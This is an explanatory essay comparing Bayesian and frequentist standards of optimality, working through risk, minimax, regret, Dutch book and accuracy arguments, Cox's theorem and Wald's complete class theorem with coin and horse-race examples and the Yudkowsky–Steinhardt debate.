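# Frequentist and Bayesian methods for learning and prediction, and the claim that Bayes is optimal

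## What it can mean for a prediction method to be optimal

Bayesian and frequentist methods are the two main families of methods for learning from data and making predictions. A Bayesian method starts with probabilities for the possible explanations of the data and revises them by a fixed rule as data come in. A frequentist method, in the wide sense common in this debate, is justified by a guarantee that holds whichever explanation is true, or whatever the data turn out to be. Both families are in daily use, but some writers claim that the Bayesian rule is the optimal way to learn, and that other methods work only as far as they approximate it. "Optimal" has several meanings in statistics, and different methods can be optimal under different meanings, even for a problem as simple as a coin of unknown bias.

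### Prior, loss and risk

Take a coin that lands heads with some unknown probability θ, its bias. A hypothesis is a claim about θ. To begin with, allow only two: the coin is fair (θ = 0.5), or it favors heads (θ = 0.7). The prior is the probability that a person gives to each hypothesis before seeing any tosses, say one half each. The coin then lands heads three times running, which has probability 0.5³ = 0.125 if it is fair and 0.7³ = 0.343 if it favors heads. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1:

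P(θ = 0.7 | three heads) = (0.5 × 0.343) / (0.5 × 0.343 + 0.5 × 0.125) ≈ 0.73

The new probability is the posterior, and replacing the prior with it is Bayesian updating, which philosophers call conditionalization. A more skeptical person who began by giving the biased coin a probability of only 1% would also apply the rule correctly but arrive at about 2.7% after the same three heads.

If θ can be anything between 0 and 1, the prior becomes a curve. Under the uniform prior, which is flat, every bias is equally likely. After x heads in 100 tosses, the posterior curve is proportional to θ^x (1 − θ)^(100 − x), and its mean is (x + 1)/102.

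A loss is a number that measures how bad an estimate, prediction or decision was, given what happened. The usual loss for estimates is squared error, so an estimate of 0.7 for a coin with θ = 0.6 has a loss of 0.1² = 0.01. A common loss for probability forecasts is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

The loss on any one set of tosses is partly luck. Risk averages the luck away: it is a method's average loss over all the data sets that could arise when one given hypothesis is true. The plain share of heads, x/100, is right on average, so its risk under squared error is simply its variance, θ(1 − θ)/100. Many other estimates have the form (x + a)/(100 + 2a), as if someone had added a imaginary heads and a imaginary tails to the record. They lean toward one half, which makes them steadier and slightly biased. Hoff (2013), in *Minimax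 estimation*, a set of lecture notes, derives a general risk formula that covers them, and for 100 tosses it comes to

risk = [a² + (100 − 4a²) θ(1 − θ)] / (100 + 2a)²

A method's risk depends on the unknown θ, so it is a curve, and the curves of sensible methods usually cross. Carnegie Mellon's *Lecture Notes 11* point out that there is usually no estimator with smaller risk than every other one at every θ. To rank methods, a statistician has to reduce each curve to something simpler, or "collapse the risk function," as lecture notes from Stanford (2015) put it, and there is more than one way to do this.

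### Four standards, one coin

A Bayesian collapses the curve by averaging it over the prior. The best method is then the one with the lowest expected loss under one's own prior, and updating always supplies it. Write δ(x) for the estimate that a method gives after data x, and L for the loss. The proof takes three lines:

1. The expected loss of δ is the sum, over all θ and x, of P(θ) P(x | θ) L(θ, δ(x)).
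2. Since P(θ) P(x | θ) = P(x) P(θ | x), this equals the sum over x of P(x) × [the sum over θ of P(θ | x) L(θ, δ(x))].
3. The choice of δ(x) affects only the bracket for that x, so the lowest total comes from making every bracket as small as possible, that is, from minimizing expected loss under the posterior.

The posterior mean minimizes expected squared error. Someone with a uniform prior therefore cannot expect any method, Bayesian or not, to do better than (x + 1)/102.

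The result holds by construction, because the method and the score use the same probabilities P(θ). Suppose a forecaster gives heads a probability of 0.8. Under that belief, the expected log loss per toss (with natural logarithms) is 0.50 for announcing 0.8 and 0.69 for announcing 0.5. If the coin is in fact fair, the average loss is 0.92 for announcing 0.8 and still 0.69 for announcing 0.5. The forecaster correctly calculated the expected loss under their own beliefs but still did worse than if they had announced 0.5. In *vae's shortform*, the LessWrong user vae also distinguishes an expected score under one's own prior from a claim about accuracy when summarizing the Bayesian position.

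Admissibility is a much less demanding standard and needs no prior. A method is admissible if no other does at least as well under every hypothesis and better under some. Estimating the bias from only the first 50 tosses is inadmissible, since its risk is θ(1 − θ)/50, twice that of x/100 for every coin that can land both ways. The estimates x/100, (x + 1)/102 and (x + 5)/110 are all admissible. So is ignoring the data and always answering 0.5, because that answer has zero risk if the coin is fair, and no other rule can match it there. Admissibility is therefore "a weak property" (Carnegie Mellon). It can rule out a method but seldom settles which one to use. This weakness matters because a theorem of Abraham Wald's, one of the main supports for the claim that Bayes is optimal, is about admissible methods.

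A cautious statistician may instead judge a method by its worst-case risk, the highest point of its risk curve. A method is minimax if no other method has a lower worst-case risk. For the coin, the minimax estimate is (x + 5)/110. The term containing θ in the risk formula above vanishes when 4a² = 100, so with a = 5 the risk is 25/110² ≈ 0.00207 for every coin.

No other rule has a lower maximum risk than the estimate (x + 5)/110. This estimate is also the posterior mean under a Beta(5, 5) prior, which peaks at one half. By the three-line proof, no rule has an average risk below 0.00207 under that prior. A rule's maximum risk is at least as high as its average, so no rule has a maximum below 0.00207 either. Hoff compares the problem to a game against an adversary who picks the prior. The adversary does best by favoring nearly fair coins, because their tosses vary the most, which makes their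 bias the hardest to estimate.

| Estimate | After 70 heads | Average risk, uniform prior | Worst-case risk | Risk if θ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x/100 | 0.700 | 0.00167 | 0.00250 | 0.00090 |
| (x + 1)/102 | 0.696 | 0.00163 | 0.00240 | 0.00093 |
| (x + 5)/110 | 0.682 | 0.00207 | 0.00207 | 0.00207 |

Which estimate is optimal depends on the standard used to compare them. The uniform-prior estimate has the lowest average expected error, though it beats the plain share of heads by only 2%. The minimax estimate has the lowest maximum expected error, but its average is about 26% higher than that of the uniform-prior estimate. For a coin with θ = 0.1, the plain share of heads has the lowest expected error of the three.

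Minimizing the worst-case risk can mean accepting much higher risk elsewhere. The minimax estimate has lower risk than x/100 only for biases between about 0.29 and 0.71, and for a coin that lands heads 1% of the time its risk is about 21 times as high. With 10,000 tosses, the range in which the minimax estimate has lower risk than the share of heads shrinks to between 0.43 and 0.57. Which estimate is minimax also depends on the loss. Hoff points out that dividing the squared error by θ(1 − θ), which gives more weight to errors about lopsided coins, makes the share of heads minimax.

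Regret, finally, does not require the coin to have a true bias. It applies to a learner who makes predictions in rounds alongside a pool of experts. An expert can be any prediction rule, whether a person, a model or a program. The learner's regret is the learner's total loss minus that of an expert, usually the best one in hindsight. Average regret is regret divided by the number of rounds. Suppose the learner calls each of the 100 tosses in advance and loses one point for every wrong call. The coin lands heads 70 times, so an expert who always calls heads loses 30 points. A learner who loses 36 points has a regret of 6 against that expert and an average regret of 0.06.

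That calculation doesn't require the tosses to be independent, or even random. Some algorithms keep average regret small over enough rounds even if an opponent chooses every outcome to make the learner predict badly. The weakness of this standard is that it only compares the learner with the best expert in the pool, so a learner can have low regret and still predict poorly if every expert does. For example, if heads and tails strictly alternate and the pool holds only "always heads" and "always tails," both experts lose 50 points, and a learner with zero regret has done no better than guessing.

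### Where the dispute comes from

Statisticians have argued about these standards for about a century. Sprenger (2013), in *Bayesianism vs. Frequentism in Statistical Inference*, sorts the schools by their central question. Bayesians ask what one should believe after seeing the data. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson (1933) asked what one should do, and designed tests that would seldom lead to a wrong decision over many uses. Their rival Ronald Fisher wanted statistics to report the evidence for or against a hypothesis, regardless of what anyone stands to gain or lose. Fisher's complaint about Bayesian reasoning was that scientists rarely have the information to justify one prior over another, not that it was illogical. He dismissed subjective degrees of belief as "mere psychological tendencies." The p-value, the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there is no real effect,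 belongs to Fisher's tradition, and quarrels over its misuse are mostly about scientific reporting.

People still object to priors. In the *Debate between N. Matloff and F. Harrell on Bayesian vs. frequentist Analysis* (2025), Norman Matloff grants that everybody acts on priors in daily life but wants them kept out of scientific research because they are subjective.

Bayesians also complain about subjectivity in frequentist methods. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Beautiful Probability* (2008) retells a story from the physicist E. T. Jaynes about two medical researchers who test the same treatment. One planned to stop after 100 patients, and the other planned to continue until the data showed a cure rate definitely above 60%. Both get 70 cures in 100 patients. A standard frequentist analysis can treat the two results differently, since the two plans could have produced different data. A Bayesian analysis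 treats them the same, because the relative probabilities of the observed cures under different hypotheses about the treatment don't depend on the plan. Yudkowsky finds it absurd that a researcher's private intentions should change the strength of the evidence.

The disagreement over the stopping plan follows from the definitions of risk and the posterior. Risk is an average over data sets that might have occurred, so it depends on when the researcher would have stopped, whereas a posterior depends on the observed data. Asking whether the stopping plan should matter is therefore the same as asking whether risk is a good criterion for judging methods.

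Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, and did much to spread the view that Bayes is a standard for all thinking. *Beautiful Probability* compares exact Bayesian calculation to the Carnot engine, a theoretical engine that sets the maximum efficiency for any real engine working between the same two temperatures. The Carnot engine is not practical to use, but engineers learn from it how efficient a real engine could be. Where the exact Bayesian calculation is feasible, Yudkowsky writes, "You will never find a statistical method that yields a better answer." Another method may still do better if it uses knowledge that the user left out of the Bayesian calculation, but once the prior includes that knowledge, Bayes again does at least as well.

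Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, challenged this view in two essays on LessWrong. His 2012 essay was conciliatory and treated the two families as tools with different strengths. The 2014 essay was openly one-sided and disputed the standard arguments for Bayesian optimality. His main objection was that those arguments identify a large set of methods that cannot be improved across the board, many of them poor, and don't help in finding a good one. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Bayesianism was meant to be the background theory that explains why algorithms work, including those frequentists invent, rather than a collection of algorithms.

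For simplicity, Steinhardt calls all non-Bayesian methods "frequentist," while granting that they vary a good deal. They include classical estimation, minimax methods, statistical learning theory (the study of how well rules fitted to a sample will do on new cases) and online learning, the field that studies regret. Fisher and Neyman might not have called all of these frequentist, since a regret guarantee, for example, involves no long-run frequencies. None of these methods depends on a prior being right for its justification.

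The coin example is a reasonable test of Yudkowsky's qualification. The minimax estimate does better than the uniform-prior one when the bias lies between about 0.31 and 0.69. A Bayesian can explain this, because adding five imaginary heads and five imaginary tails amounts to a prior belief that the coin is probably not far from fair. But it is strange to call this prior a belief, because the number of imaginary heads is half the square root of the number of tosses. It is 5 for 100 tosses, 10 for 400 and 50 for 10,000, and no one's opinion of a coin should depend on how often they plan to toss it. The Bayesian description of the rule is mathematically correct, but a person trying to write down their honest beliefs would not have arrived at the rule. Much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Steinhardt is about whether such a description explains the method's success.

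### Three questions that tend to run together

Bayesians and frequentists disagree about what probability means. Subjective Bayesians treat it as a degree of belief, so they can speak of the probability that a particular coin is fair. On the frequentist view, probability is how often something happens in a long run of repetitions, and a particular coin is either fair or not. Both sides accept Bayes' rule. If a coin comes from a factory where 1% of the output is known to favor heads, both will apply the rule in the same way.

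Yudkowsky's claim concerns the separate question of how an ideal reasoner would think with unlimited time and computing power. In the later essay *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking*, Yudkowsky defends the idea that a path can be optimal even if no algorithm we could run would find it. One argument about ideal reasoning is that a person whose betting odds break the laws of probability can be led into a sure loss. Critics reply that such arguments prove less than people think. According to *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian*, a post on LessWrong, none of the usual theorems shows that the prior should summarize what the reasoner personally knows. The post gives priority to two other requirements: the reasoner should close in on the truth given endless data, and events the reasoner calls 70% likely should happen about 70% of the time. A reasoner without internal contradictions can still fail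 both requirements.

A practical question is which algorithm to run on a given problem, with the data and computer available. Steinhardt wanted the debate to center on this, and complained in 2012 that people let their philosophical views determine which software they use. Someone can think of probability as degree of belief, hold that an ideal reasoner would update, and still run a frequentist algorithm because the exact update would take longer than the age of the universe. It is also possible to reject that ideal and use Bayesian software every day. *Against strong bayesianism*, another LessWrong post, criticizes the ideal but explicitly does not object to Bayesian statistical methods. In *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma*, a dialogue between a defender of each side, the frequentist describes the approach as taking an algorithm that seems sensible and working out what guarantees it has.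 Under that description, the approach can be applied to any algorithm, including a Bayesian one.

In *Bayesian inferences and frequentist evaluations*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) argues that Bayesian and frequentist statistics are not direct competitors, because the first is a framework for producing inferences and the second is a framework for evaluating them. He credits Donald Rubin with the idea. An analyst can derive an estimate from a prior and then study how it would perform over many data sets. If the evaluation averages over the same prior, it is uninformative, because a Bayesian method passes automatically. Gelman is not interested in minimax either. He finds evaluations between these two extremes useful, such as averaging over plausible values of the unknown quantity that differ from the prior, or over data that arise in some other way than the model assumes.

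Such a check is easy to do for the coin. Suppose the coins people actually bring in have biases spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6. The average risks are then 0.00247 for x/100, 0.00237 for (x + 1)/102 and 0.00207 for the minimax estimate, (x + 5)/110, which is the best of the three. If the biases are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, the average risks are 0.00047, 0.00053 and 0.00207, so the minimax estimate has about four times the average risk of either of the others. The evaluator still has to decide which coins to average over. Gelman acknowledges that people can get this wrong too, and that not every frequentist evaluation suits the problem it is applied to.

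## Setting betting odds: the argument from sure loss

A well-known argument that beliefs should obey the laws of probability uses betting. A bookmaker sells tickets on a race between three horses, A, B and C, and each ticket pays 1 if its horse wins. One customer considers 0.50 a fair price for the ticket on A, 0.40 for B and 0.30 for C, and buys all three for 1.20. Whichever horse wins, the customer gets 1 back and loses 0.20. If the customer's prices had been 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20, the bookmaker would have bought all three tickets from the customer for 0.90, and the customer would have owed 1 whichever horse won. The customer avoids a sure loss only if the prices add up to exactly 1.

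A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. The philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned the idea in passing in 1926, and the statistician Bruno de Finetti developed it in the 1930s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the general theorem that if someone's prices break any of three rules, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss to one side. The first rule is that no ticket has a negative price. The second is that a ticket on something certain costs its full payout. The third is that if two things can't both happen, a ticket on "one or the other" costs as much as the two separate tickets together.

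Suppose the customer values A at 0.50 and B at 0.40 but a ticket on "A or B" at 0.80. The bookmaker sells the customer the separate tickets for 0.90, buys the combined ticket from them for 0.80, and keeps the 0.10 difference, because the payouts cancel. De Finetti called prices coherent if no combination of bets at those prices guarantees the customer a loss.

John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955: if the prices follow the three rules, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. The converse matters because the theorem would be a poor reason to obey the rules if people who obeyed them were just as exposed to a sure loss. To see why it holds, note that each bet at those prices has an expected value of zero under the bettor's own probabilities. Any finite set of them therefore does too, whereas a set that lost money in every possible case would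 have a negative expected value.

Nobody disputes the mathematics, but getting from the theorem to a rule about belief takes further assumptions. One is that a person who believes something to degree 0.40 will buy or sell a ticket on it at 0.40, whichever the bookmaker prefers. Real traders quote separate prices for buying and selling. A customer who pays at most 0.45, 0.35 and 0.10 for the three tickets, and sells them for no less than 0.55, 0.45 and 0.20, can't be forced into a sure loss. The philosopher Brian Hedden points out that assuming a single price means assuming part of the conclusion, that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1.

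The argument also assumes that someone who finds each of several bets acceptable will accept them all together. But a person with four dollars who needs two for the bus may be happy to risk two dollars on either of two bets and still refuse to take both, because losing both would mean walking home.

People can also refuse to bet. Alan Hájek points out that incoherent prices also expose the person who sets them to a possible sure gain, if the other side trades in the wrong direction, so there is a "Czech book" argument for being incoherent. Hájek repairs the sure-loss argument by assuming that people accept favorable bets as well as exactly fair ones, which breaks the symmetry between the two arguments.

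Because of these problems, many defenders treat the bookmaker as an illustration of the underlying fault, which is valuing the same thing in two ways. This reading goes back to Ramsey, who wrote that the choices of a person with incoherent beliefs "would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered him." The customer who prices "A or B" at 0.80 as one ticket and 0.90 as two has made that mistake even if no one exploits it.

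I think this version of the argument is better, but its standard is still hard to meet for people who can't work out every consequence of what they know. A very large number is either prime or it isn't, so any price strictly between 0 and 1 for the ticket "this number is prime" allows a sure loss. Someone who hasn't done the calculation may still have good reason to set the price at 0.5.

### Changing odds as news comes in

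Coherence at a single moment does not limit how beliefs change over time. A bettor could set coherent odds in the morning and, without learning anything, set completely different coherent odds in the afternoon. To support Bayesian updating, the argument has to cover bets placed at different times. David Lewis constructed such a version, which Paul Teller reported in 1973.

Suppose a bettor gives rain before the race a probability of 0.5, and gives "it rains and A wins" a probability of 0.3. Bayes' rule then sets the probability of A after rain at 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The bettor plans to go to 0.5 instead. A bookmaker who knows the plan sells them three tickets, each at a price the bettor considers fair:

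1. For 0.30, a ticket that pays 1 if it rains and A wins.
2. For 0.30, a ticket that pays 0.60 if it stays dry.
3. For 0.05, a ticket that pays 0.10 if it rains.

The bettor has now paid 0.65. If it stays dry, they collect 0.60 and are down 0.05. If it rains, they collect 0.10 on the third ticket, and the first ticket is now a plain bet on A. The bookmaker buys it back at the bettor's new price of 0.50, so the bettor is again down 0.05 before the race starts. The loss equals the gap between the planned and the Bayesian probability, multiplied by the probability of rain. If the bettor had planned a new price above 0.6, the bookmaker would have reversed every trade. Brian Skyrms proved the converse, that no such strategy works against a bettor who updates by Bayes' rule.

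The bookmaker has to know the bettor's plan in advance. Bas van Fraassen observed that if a bettor has no plan, and simply finds after the rain that 0.5 feels right, the bookmaker cannot tell beforehand which tickets to sell and which to buy. The argument therefore counts against announcing a non-Bayesian rule, but not against every non-Bayesian change of mind.

The possible pieces of news must also not overlap. Dmitri Gallow showed that a bettor who updates on overlapping news can suffer a sure loss because they follow Bayes' rule. For example, suppose all three horses start with probability 1/3, and after the race a steward will name one losing horse other than A. If the bettor updates only on "C lost," the probability of A rises to 1/2, and "B lost" has the same effect. So the bookmaker buys a ticket on A from the bettor at 1/3 before the announcement and sells it back at 1/2 afterwards.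 The bettor can avoid this loss by updating on the fact that the steward *said* C lost, which leaves A at 1/3 if the steward chooses at random when both B and C have lost. The bettor can therefore still use Bayes' rule, but needs a model of how the evidence reaches them.

Pettigrew (2019), in *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, identifies another assumption, that the plan allows exactly one response to each piece of news. His example is a meteorologist who gives a 60% probability to a hurricane hitting Panama City, 20% to Pensacola, and the rest to two towns outside Florida. On learning that it hit Florida, she should raise the first two probabilities to 75% and 25%. A looser rule might let her choose either 70% and 30% or 80% and 20%. Pettigrew examines four standard arguments for updating and finds that all of them, in their usual form, exclude such rules by assumption.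 One argument needs the assumption, and whether the other three do depends on how one reformulates them. He finds this awkward for subjective Bayesians, who let people choose almost any prior but allow no freedom in updating it.

A sure loss over time isn't always a sign of irrationality, either. William Talbott imagined a person who is 99% sure that she ate spaghetti last night. She has it about one night in ten, so in a year, when she has forgotten last night's dinner, she will put the probability that she ate spaghetti at 10%. A bookmaker could sell her a ticket on it now for 0.99 and buy it back next year for 0.10. She can foresee the loss, but it comes from forgetting, and lowering her confidence today would be silly.

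### Arguments without a bookmaker

Several other theorems reach similar conclusions without gambling. The physicist Richard Cox (1946) assumed that plausibility is a number and set two main requirements. The plausibility of "not V" should depend only on the plausibility of V, and the plausibility of "V and W" should depend only on the plausibility of V and the plausibility of W given V. Under some smoothness conditions, Cox concluded that the numbers in any such system can be rescaled to obey the usual laws of probability. The physicist E. T. Jaynes made this theorem central to his textbook.

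In *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, Halpern (2011; conference version 1996) constructed a system with only 12 possible states for which the conclusion is false. Cox's proof needs a rule for combining plausibilities that, given three in a chain, gives the same answer whether it combines the first two or the last two first. Multiplication has this property, since 3/5 × 5/11 × 11/19 is 3/19 either way. Halpern started from ordinary probabilities and, for some comparisons only, shifted a tiny weight δ from one state to another. In the altered system, combining the first two numbers first gives 3/19, and combining the last two first gives (3 − δ)/19. The system meets both of Cox's requirements and its combining rule is smooth, but no relabeling of its plausibilities turns them into probabilities.

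The theorem can be repaired. Halpern, in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, acknowledged that Cox had explicitly assumed that the order of combination doesn't matter. Even with that assumption, the proof requires a further equation about negation, which Halpern finds hard to see as natural. Another repair assumes so many statements that their plausibilities come arbitrarily close to every value in the range. This excludes finite problems unless one adds irrelevant statements, such as ones about tosses of a fair coin. *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* (2015) gives a variant that works for finite problems too, and points out that Jaynes's own proof is incorrect as written. All these versions need assumptions beyond the common sense that Cox appealed to. They also concern only how to combine plausibilities, and leave open which ones to start from.

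John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern began with preferences among lotteries. Their four axioms are that a person can compare any two lotteries, that their preferences don't form a cycle, that mixing two lotteries with the same third one doesn't reverse the preference between them, and that small enough changes in probability don't overturn a strict preference. Anyone who satisfies all four chooses as if maximizing expected utility, where utility is a number for how much they value an outcome. The lotteries come with known probabilities, so the theorem doesn't show how to learn them.

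Leonard Savage (1954) closed this gap by starting from preferences among acts with uncertain results and deriving both the utilities and the probabilities. Savage's axioms exclude judging acts by their worst case. Suppose one act pays 2 if it rains, another pays 1 if it rains, and both pay the same if it stays dry. Savage requires that the size of the shared dry payment not affect the choice, but a person who looks only at the worst case prefers the first act when both pay 3 in dry weather and is indifferent when both pay 0.

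That is an objection to minimax reasoning only for people who find the axiom compelling. *There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this point about the whole family of theorems. It argues that none of the theorems of Savage, von Neumann and Morgenstern, or Cox proves that someone who violates the axioms will pursue a strategy that is worse than some available alternative whatever happens. One critic replied that the post defines "coherence theorem" so narrowly that everyone else counts as mistaken, but the theorems' force depends on their axioms whatever they are called.

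Some philosophers prefer to argue from accuracy, since beliefs are meant to fit the world whether or not anyone acts on them. Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, proved that updating by Bayes' rule is the only plan that maximizes expected accuracy, calculated from one's own prior. The proof requires a measure of accuracy, such as squared error, under which any set of probabilities has the highest expected accuracy when the expectation is calculated from those same probabilities.

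Under the bettor's prior in the rain example, A's chance after rain is 0.6, so the expected squared error on A in wet races is 0.24 for announcing 0.6 and 0.25 for announcing 0.5. The proof makes this comparison for each piece of news that might arrive and adds up the results. Like the three-line proof that the posterior minimizes expected loss, it gives no guarantee to a bettor whose prior is wrong.

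The theorem also assumes that people should maximize an average. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), Catrin Campbell-Moore and Bernhard Salow found that planners who give extra weight to bad outcomes get a different updating rule. Ray Briggs and Richard Pettigrew removed the average in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization* (2018). They score the prior and the updating plan together. If the plan isn't Bayesian, some other prior and plan have a better combined score in every possible state of the world. This is the closest accuracy equivalent of the bookmaker's sure profit, and it doesn't rely on the prior being right. But the better pair may include a different prior, so their result doesn't show that changing only the plan would make a person more accurate in every state.

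### How much accuracy coherence buys

De Finetti proved a similar result for beliefs at a single time. For every incoherent forecast there is a coherent one with a smaller squared error whatever happens, and no forecast beats a coherent one in this way. Later work extended the result to many other measures of accuracy. This result is the best evidence that coherence improves beliefs as well as bets.

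Suppose horse A wins 80% of races, and B and C win 10% each. One forecaster announces probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.10 for A, B and C, which add up to 1.05. Another announces 0.20, 0.40 and 0.40, which add up to 1.

| Forecast for A, B, C | Coherent? | Squared error if A wins | If B wins | If C wins | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.15, 0.10 | No | 0.0725 | 1.3725 | 1.4725 | 0.3425 |
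| 0.783, 0.133, 0.083 | Yes | 0.0717 | 1.3717 | 1.4717 | 0.3417 |
| 0.20, 0.40, 0.40 | Yes | 0.9600 | 0.5600 | 0.5600 | 0.8800 |
| 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | Yes | 0.0600 | 1.4600 | 1.4600 | 0.3400 |

The second row is the coherent forecast whose existence de Finetti's theorem guarantees. We get it by subtracting a third of the 0.05 excess from each number. Geometrically, a forecast is a point in space, and the coherent forecasts form a triangle whose corners are the three possible results. The squared error is the squared distance to the corner for the horse that won. The subtraction moves the point at right angles onto the triangle, so by Pythagoras' theorem its squared distance to every corner falls by the same amount, 0.05²/3, or about 0.0008.

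So the incoherent forecaster would do better with the neighbor, even without knowing anything about horses, but the gain is tiny. The coherent forecaster in the third row has an average error more than two and a half times the incoherent forecaster's, yet no other forecast is certain in advance to beat it. Compared with the true frequencies in the last row, the incoherent forecast has an excess error of 0.0025 and the coherent one 0.54, or 216 times as much.

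A bookmaker who knows nothing about racing can sell the incoherent forecaster one ticket on each horse and earn a certain 0.05. The theorem protects the coherent forecaster only from a guaranteed loss, so a bookmaker who knows the horses can still profit on average by buying a ticket on A for 0.20 and selling tickets on B and C for 0.40 each. The forecaster would gain 0.40 in one race out of five and lose 1.60 in each of the other four, an average loss of 1.20 per race.

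In the table, the incoherent forecaster had A exactly right at 0.80, but the neighbor has it at 0.783. No coherent forecast that keeps A at 0.80 has a smaller squared error whoever wins. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson base an objection on a similar case. Someone knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of heads, and believes in heads to degree 0.7 and in tails to degree 0.6. Under squared error, every forecast that is certain to be more accurate gives heads a probability other than the 0.7 that the evidence supports. The person should surely keep heads at 0.7 and lower tails to 0.3, but the reason is what they know about the coin, not the guaranteed improvement. Aaron Bronfman raises a related objection that different measures of accuracy can lead to different neighbors, so an incoherent person may not know which way to move.

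### Consistency or agreement with reality

Steinhardt's 2014 essay, *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, makes a practical version of this complaint. He would rather spend time trying to agree with reality than to be internally consistent. He imagines an analyst at the trading firm Jane Street about to run a program that will make thousands of dollars. A colleague insists on adding checks that no subset of the trades loses money. The checks would slow the program down, and the analyst would do better to write another profitable program.

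Yudkowsky answered in the comments that this was beside the point. He claimed that a principle that inherently produces Dutch books can't be the right account of reasoning, because it would still give some wrong answers to a reasoner with unlimited computing power and "well-calibrated prior knowledge." He wasn't recommending that anyone add Dutch book checks to their software. He also said he would change his mind only if someone refuted the Dutch book argument, Cox's theorem, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and a further theorem about decision rules, and offered an alternative that survived the same scrutiny. Another commenter then pointed to Halpern's counterexample.

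Yudkowsky is right that incoherence reveals an error. Prices of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.10 can't all match the true frequencies, and we can know this without watching a race. An ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power would also solve the problem of the large prime number, because it could do the calculation. Steinhardt's analogy doesn't refute Yudkowsky's claim, because the analogy is about how people should use limited time.

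But the reply relies heavily on the phrase "well-calibrated prior knowledge." A calibrated forecaster's 70% predictions come true about 70% of the time, so the reply already assumes much of the agreement with reality that Steinhardt was asking for, which coherence can't provide. In the thread, Steinhardt repeated his main objection, that many of the methods that can't be improved across the board are "horrible," and said that his criticism of von Neumann and Morgenstern was essentially the same.

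It is also less clear than Yudkowsky suggests which frequentist methods are open to a sure loss. A method that outputs probabilities adding up to 1 is coherent at any given moment, whatever its justification, but its probabilities at different times can conflict. The minimax estimate for a coin, for example, adds imaginary tosses, and their number depends on how many real tosses are planned. After 70 heads in 100 planned tosses, someone who used the corresponding priors to set betting odds would pay 0.682 for a ticket on heads at the next toss. If they then heard that the experiment would continue to 400 tosses, they would sell the ticket back for 0.667, although they had learned nothing about the coin. A frequentist can reply that the estimates were never meant to be betting odds, and that the limit on the worst-case risk still holds.

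The arguments still support a modest case for Bayes. People who already have probabilities they trust should make them obey the rules of probability, and if they commit to a plan for revising them, the Bayesian plan is the natural one. The arguments don't establish which probabilities deserve that trust. Suppose a bettor's prior is equivalent to having seen 10,000 imaginary races, of which A won 2,000. The bettor then watches A win 80 of the next 100 real races and correctly uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of A from 0.20 to 0.206. No bookmaker can guarantee a profit from this bettor, but one who has watched the same races and buys tickets on A from the bettor can expect to make about 0.59 on each.

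## Estimating several averages at once: Wald's theorem and Stein's estimator

Coherence protects a bettor only from guaranteed losses. Abraham Wald, who founded statistical decision theory in the 1940s, gave an argument for Bayes that doesn't involve betting. A method is admissible if no other method's risk is at least as low everywhere and lower somewhere. Wald proved in his complete class theorem that, under certain conditions, every admissible method is a Bayes rule, meaning that it minimizes expected loss under some prior.

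People often shorten the theorem to "every non-Bayesian method is worse than some Bayesian method." Steinhardt used nearly these words in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, and at first wrote "strictly worse." The commenter Cyan replied that the theorem is weaker, since it only guarantees that a non-Bayesian method has a higher risk in at least one possible world. Steinhardt agreed and corrected the wording. The theorem also guarantees only that some prior gives a better method. A Bayesian who starts from another prior may do far worse, though the short version is easily misread to mean that any Bayesian will do better than any non-Bayesian.

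With finitely many hypotheses, the correct statement has two parts:

- Every admissible rule is a Bayes rule for some prior.
- A Bayes rule is admissible if its prior gives every hypothesis a positive probability.

### A picture of the proof

Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 70% of the time. A player sees one toss and has to say which coin it is, losing one point for a wrong answer. Four rules are possible without randomizing:

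| Rule | Risk if fair | Risk if biased |
|---|---|---|
| Always say "fair" | 0 | 1 |
| Always say "biased" | 1 | 0 |
| "Biased" after heads, "fair" after tails | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| "Fair" after heads, "biased" after tails | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Each rule is a point on a graph with the two risks as its axes. A player can also pick between two rules at random, which gives every point on the straight line between them. The achievable points therefore form a convex set, a shape with no dents or holes. Here it has four corners, and better rules lie toward the lower left. The proof that an admissible rule must be a Bayes rule goes as follows:

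1. Mark the rule's point, and shade all the points that would improve on it. They lie below it, to its left, or both. None is achievable, because the rule is admissible.
2. The shaded region is also convex. Two convex sets with no point in common always have a straight line between them, and this line passes through the rule's own point.
3. Write the line as p × (risk if fair) + q × (risk if biased) = c, with the achievable points on the side where the sum is at least c. Neither p nor q can be negative, or the shaded region would cross the line somewhere far down or far to the left. Rescale them so that they add up to 1.
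4. The sum is now the average risk under a prior that gives probability p to "fair" and q to "biased." No achievable point has an average below c, so the rule is a Bayes rule for that prior.

With more hypotheses, the graph has more dimensions and a flat surface replaces the line, but the argument is the same. In the example, answering "biased" after heads and "fair" after tails is best for anyone who gives the fair coin a prior probability between 0.375 and about 0.583. For anyone whose prior is outside that range, it is best to ignore the toss and give the same answer either way.

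The result depends on allowing random choice. *Complete Class*, a post on LessWrong, gives an example with gains instead of losses. A safe action is worth 2 in each of two possible worlds. A second action is worth 1 in the first world and 10 in the second, and a third is worth 10 in the first and 1 in the second. Neither alternative beats the safe action in both worlds, so without random choice the safe action is admissible, yet no prior favors it. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the two alternatives is worth 5.5 on average in either world, which makes the safe action inadmissible.

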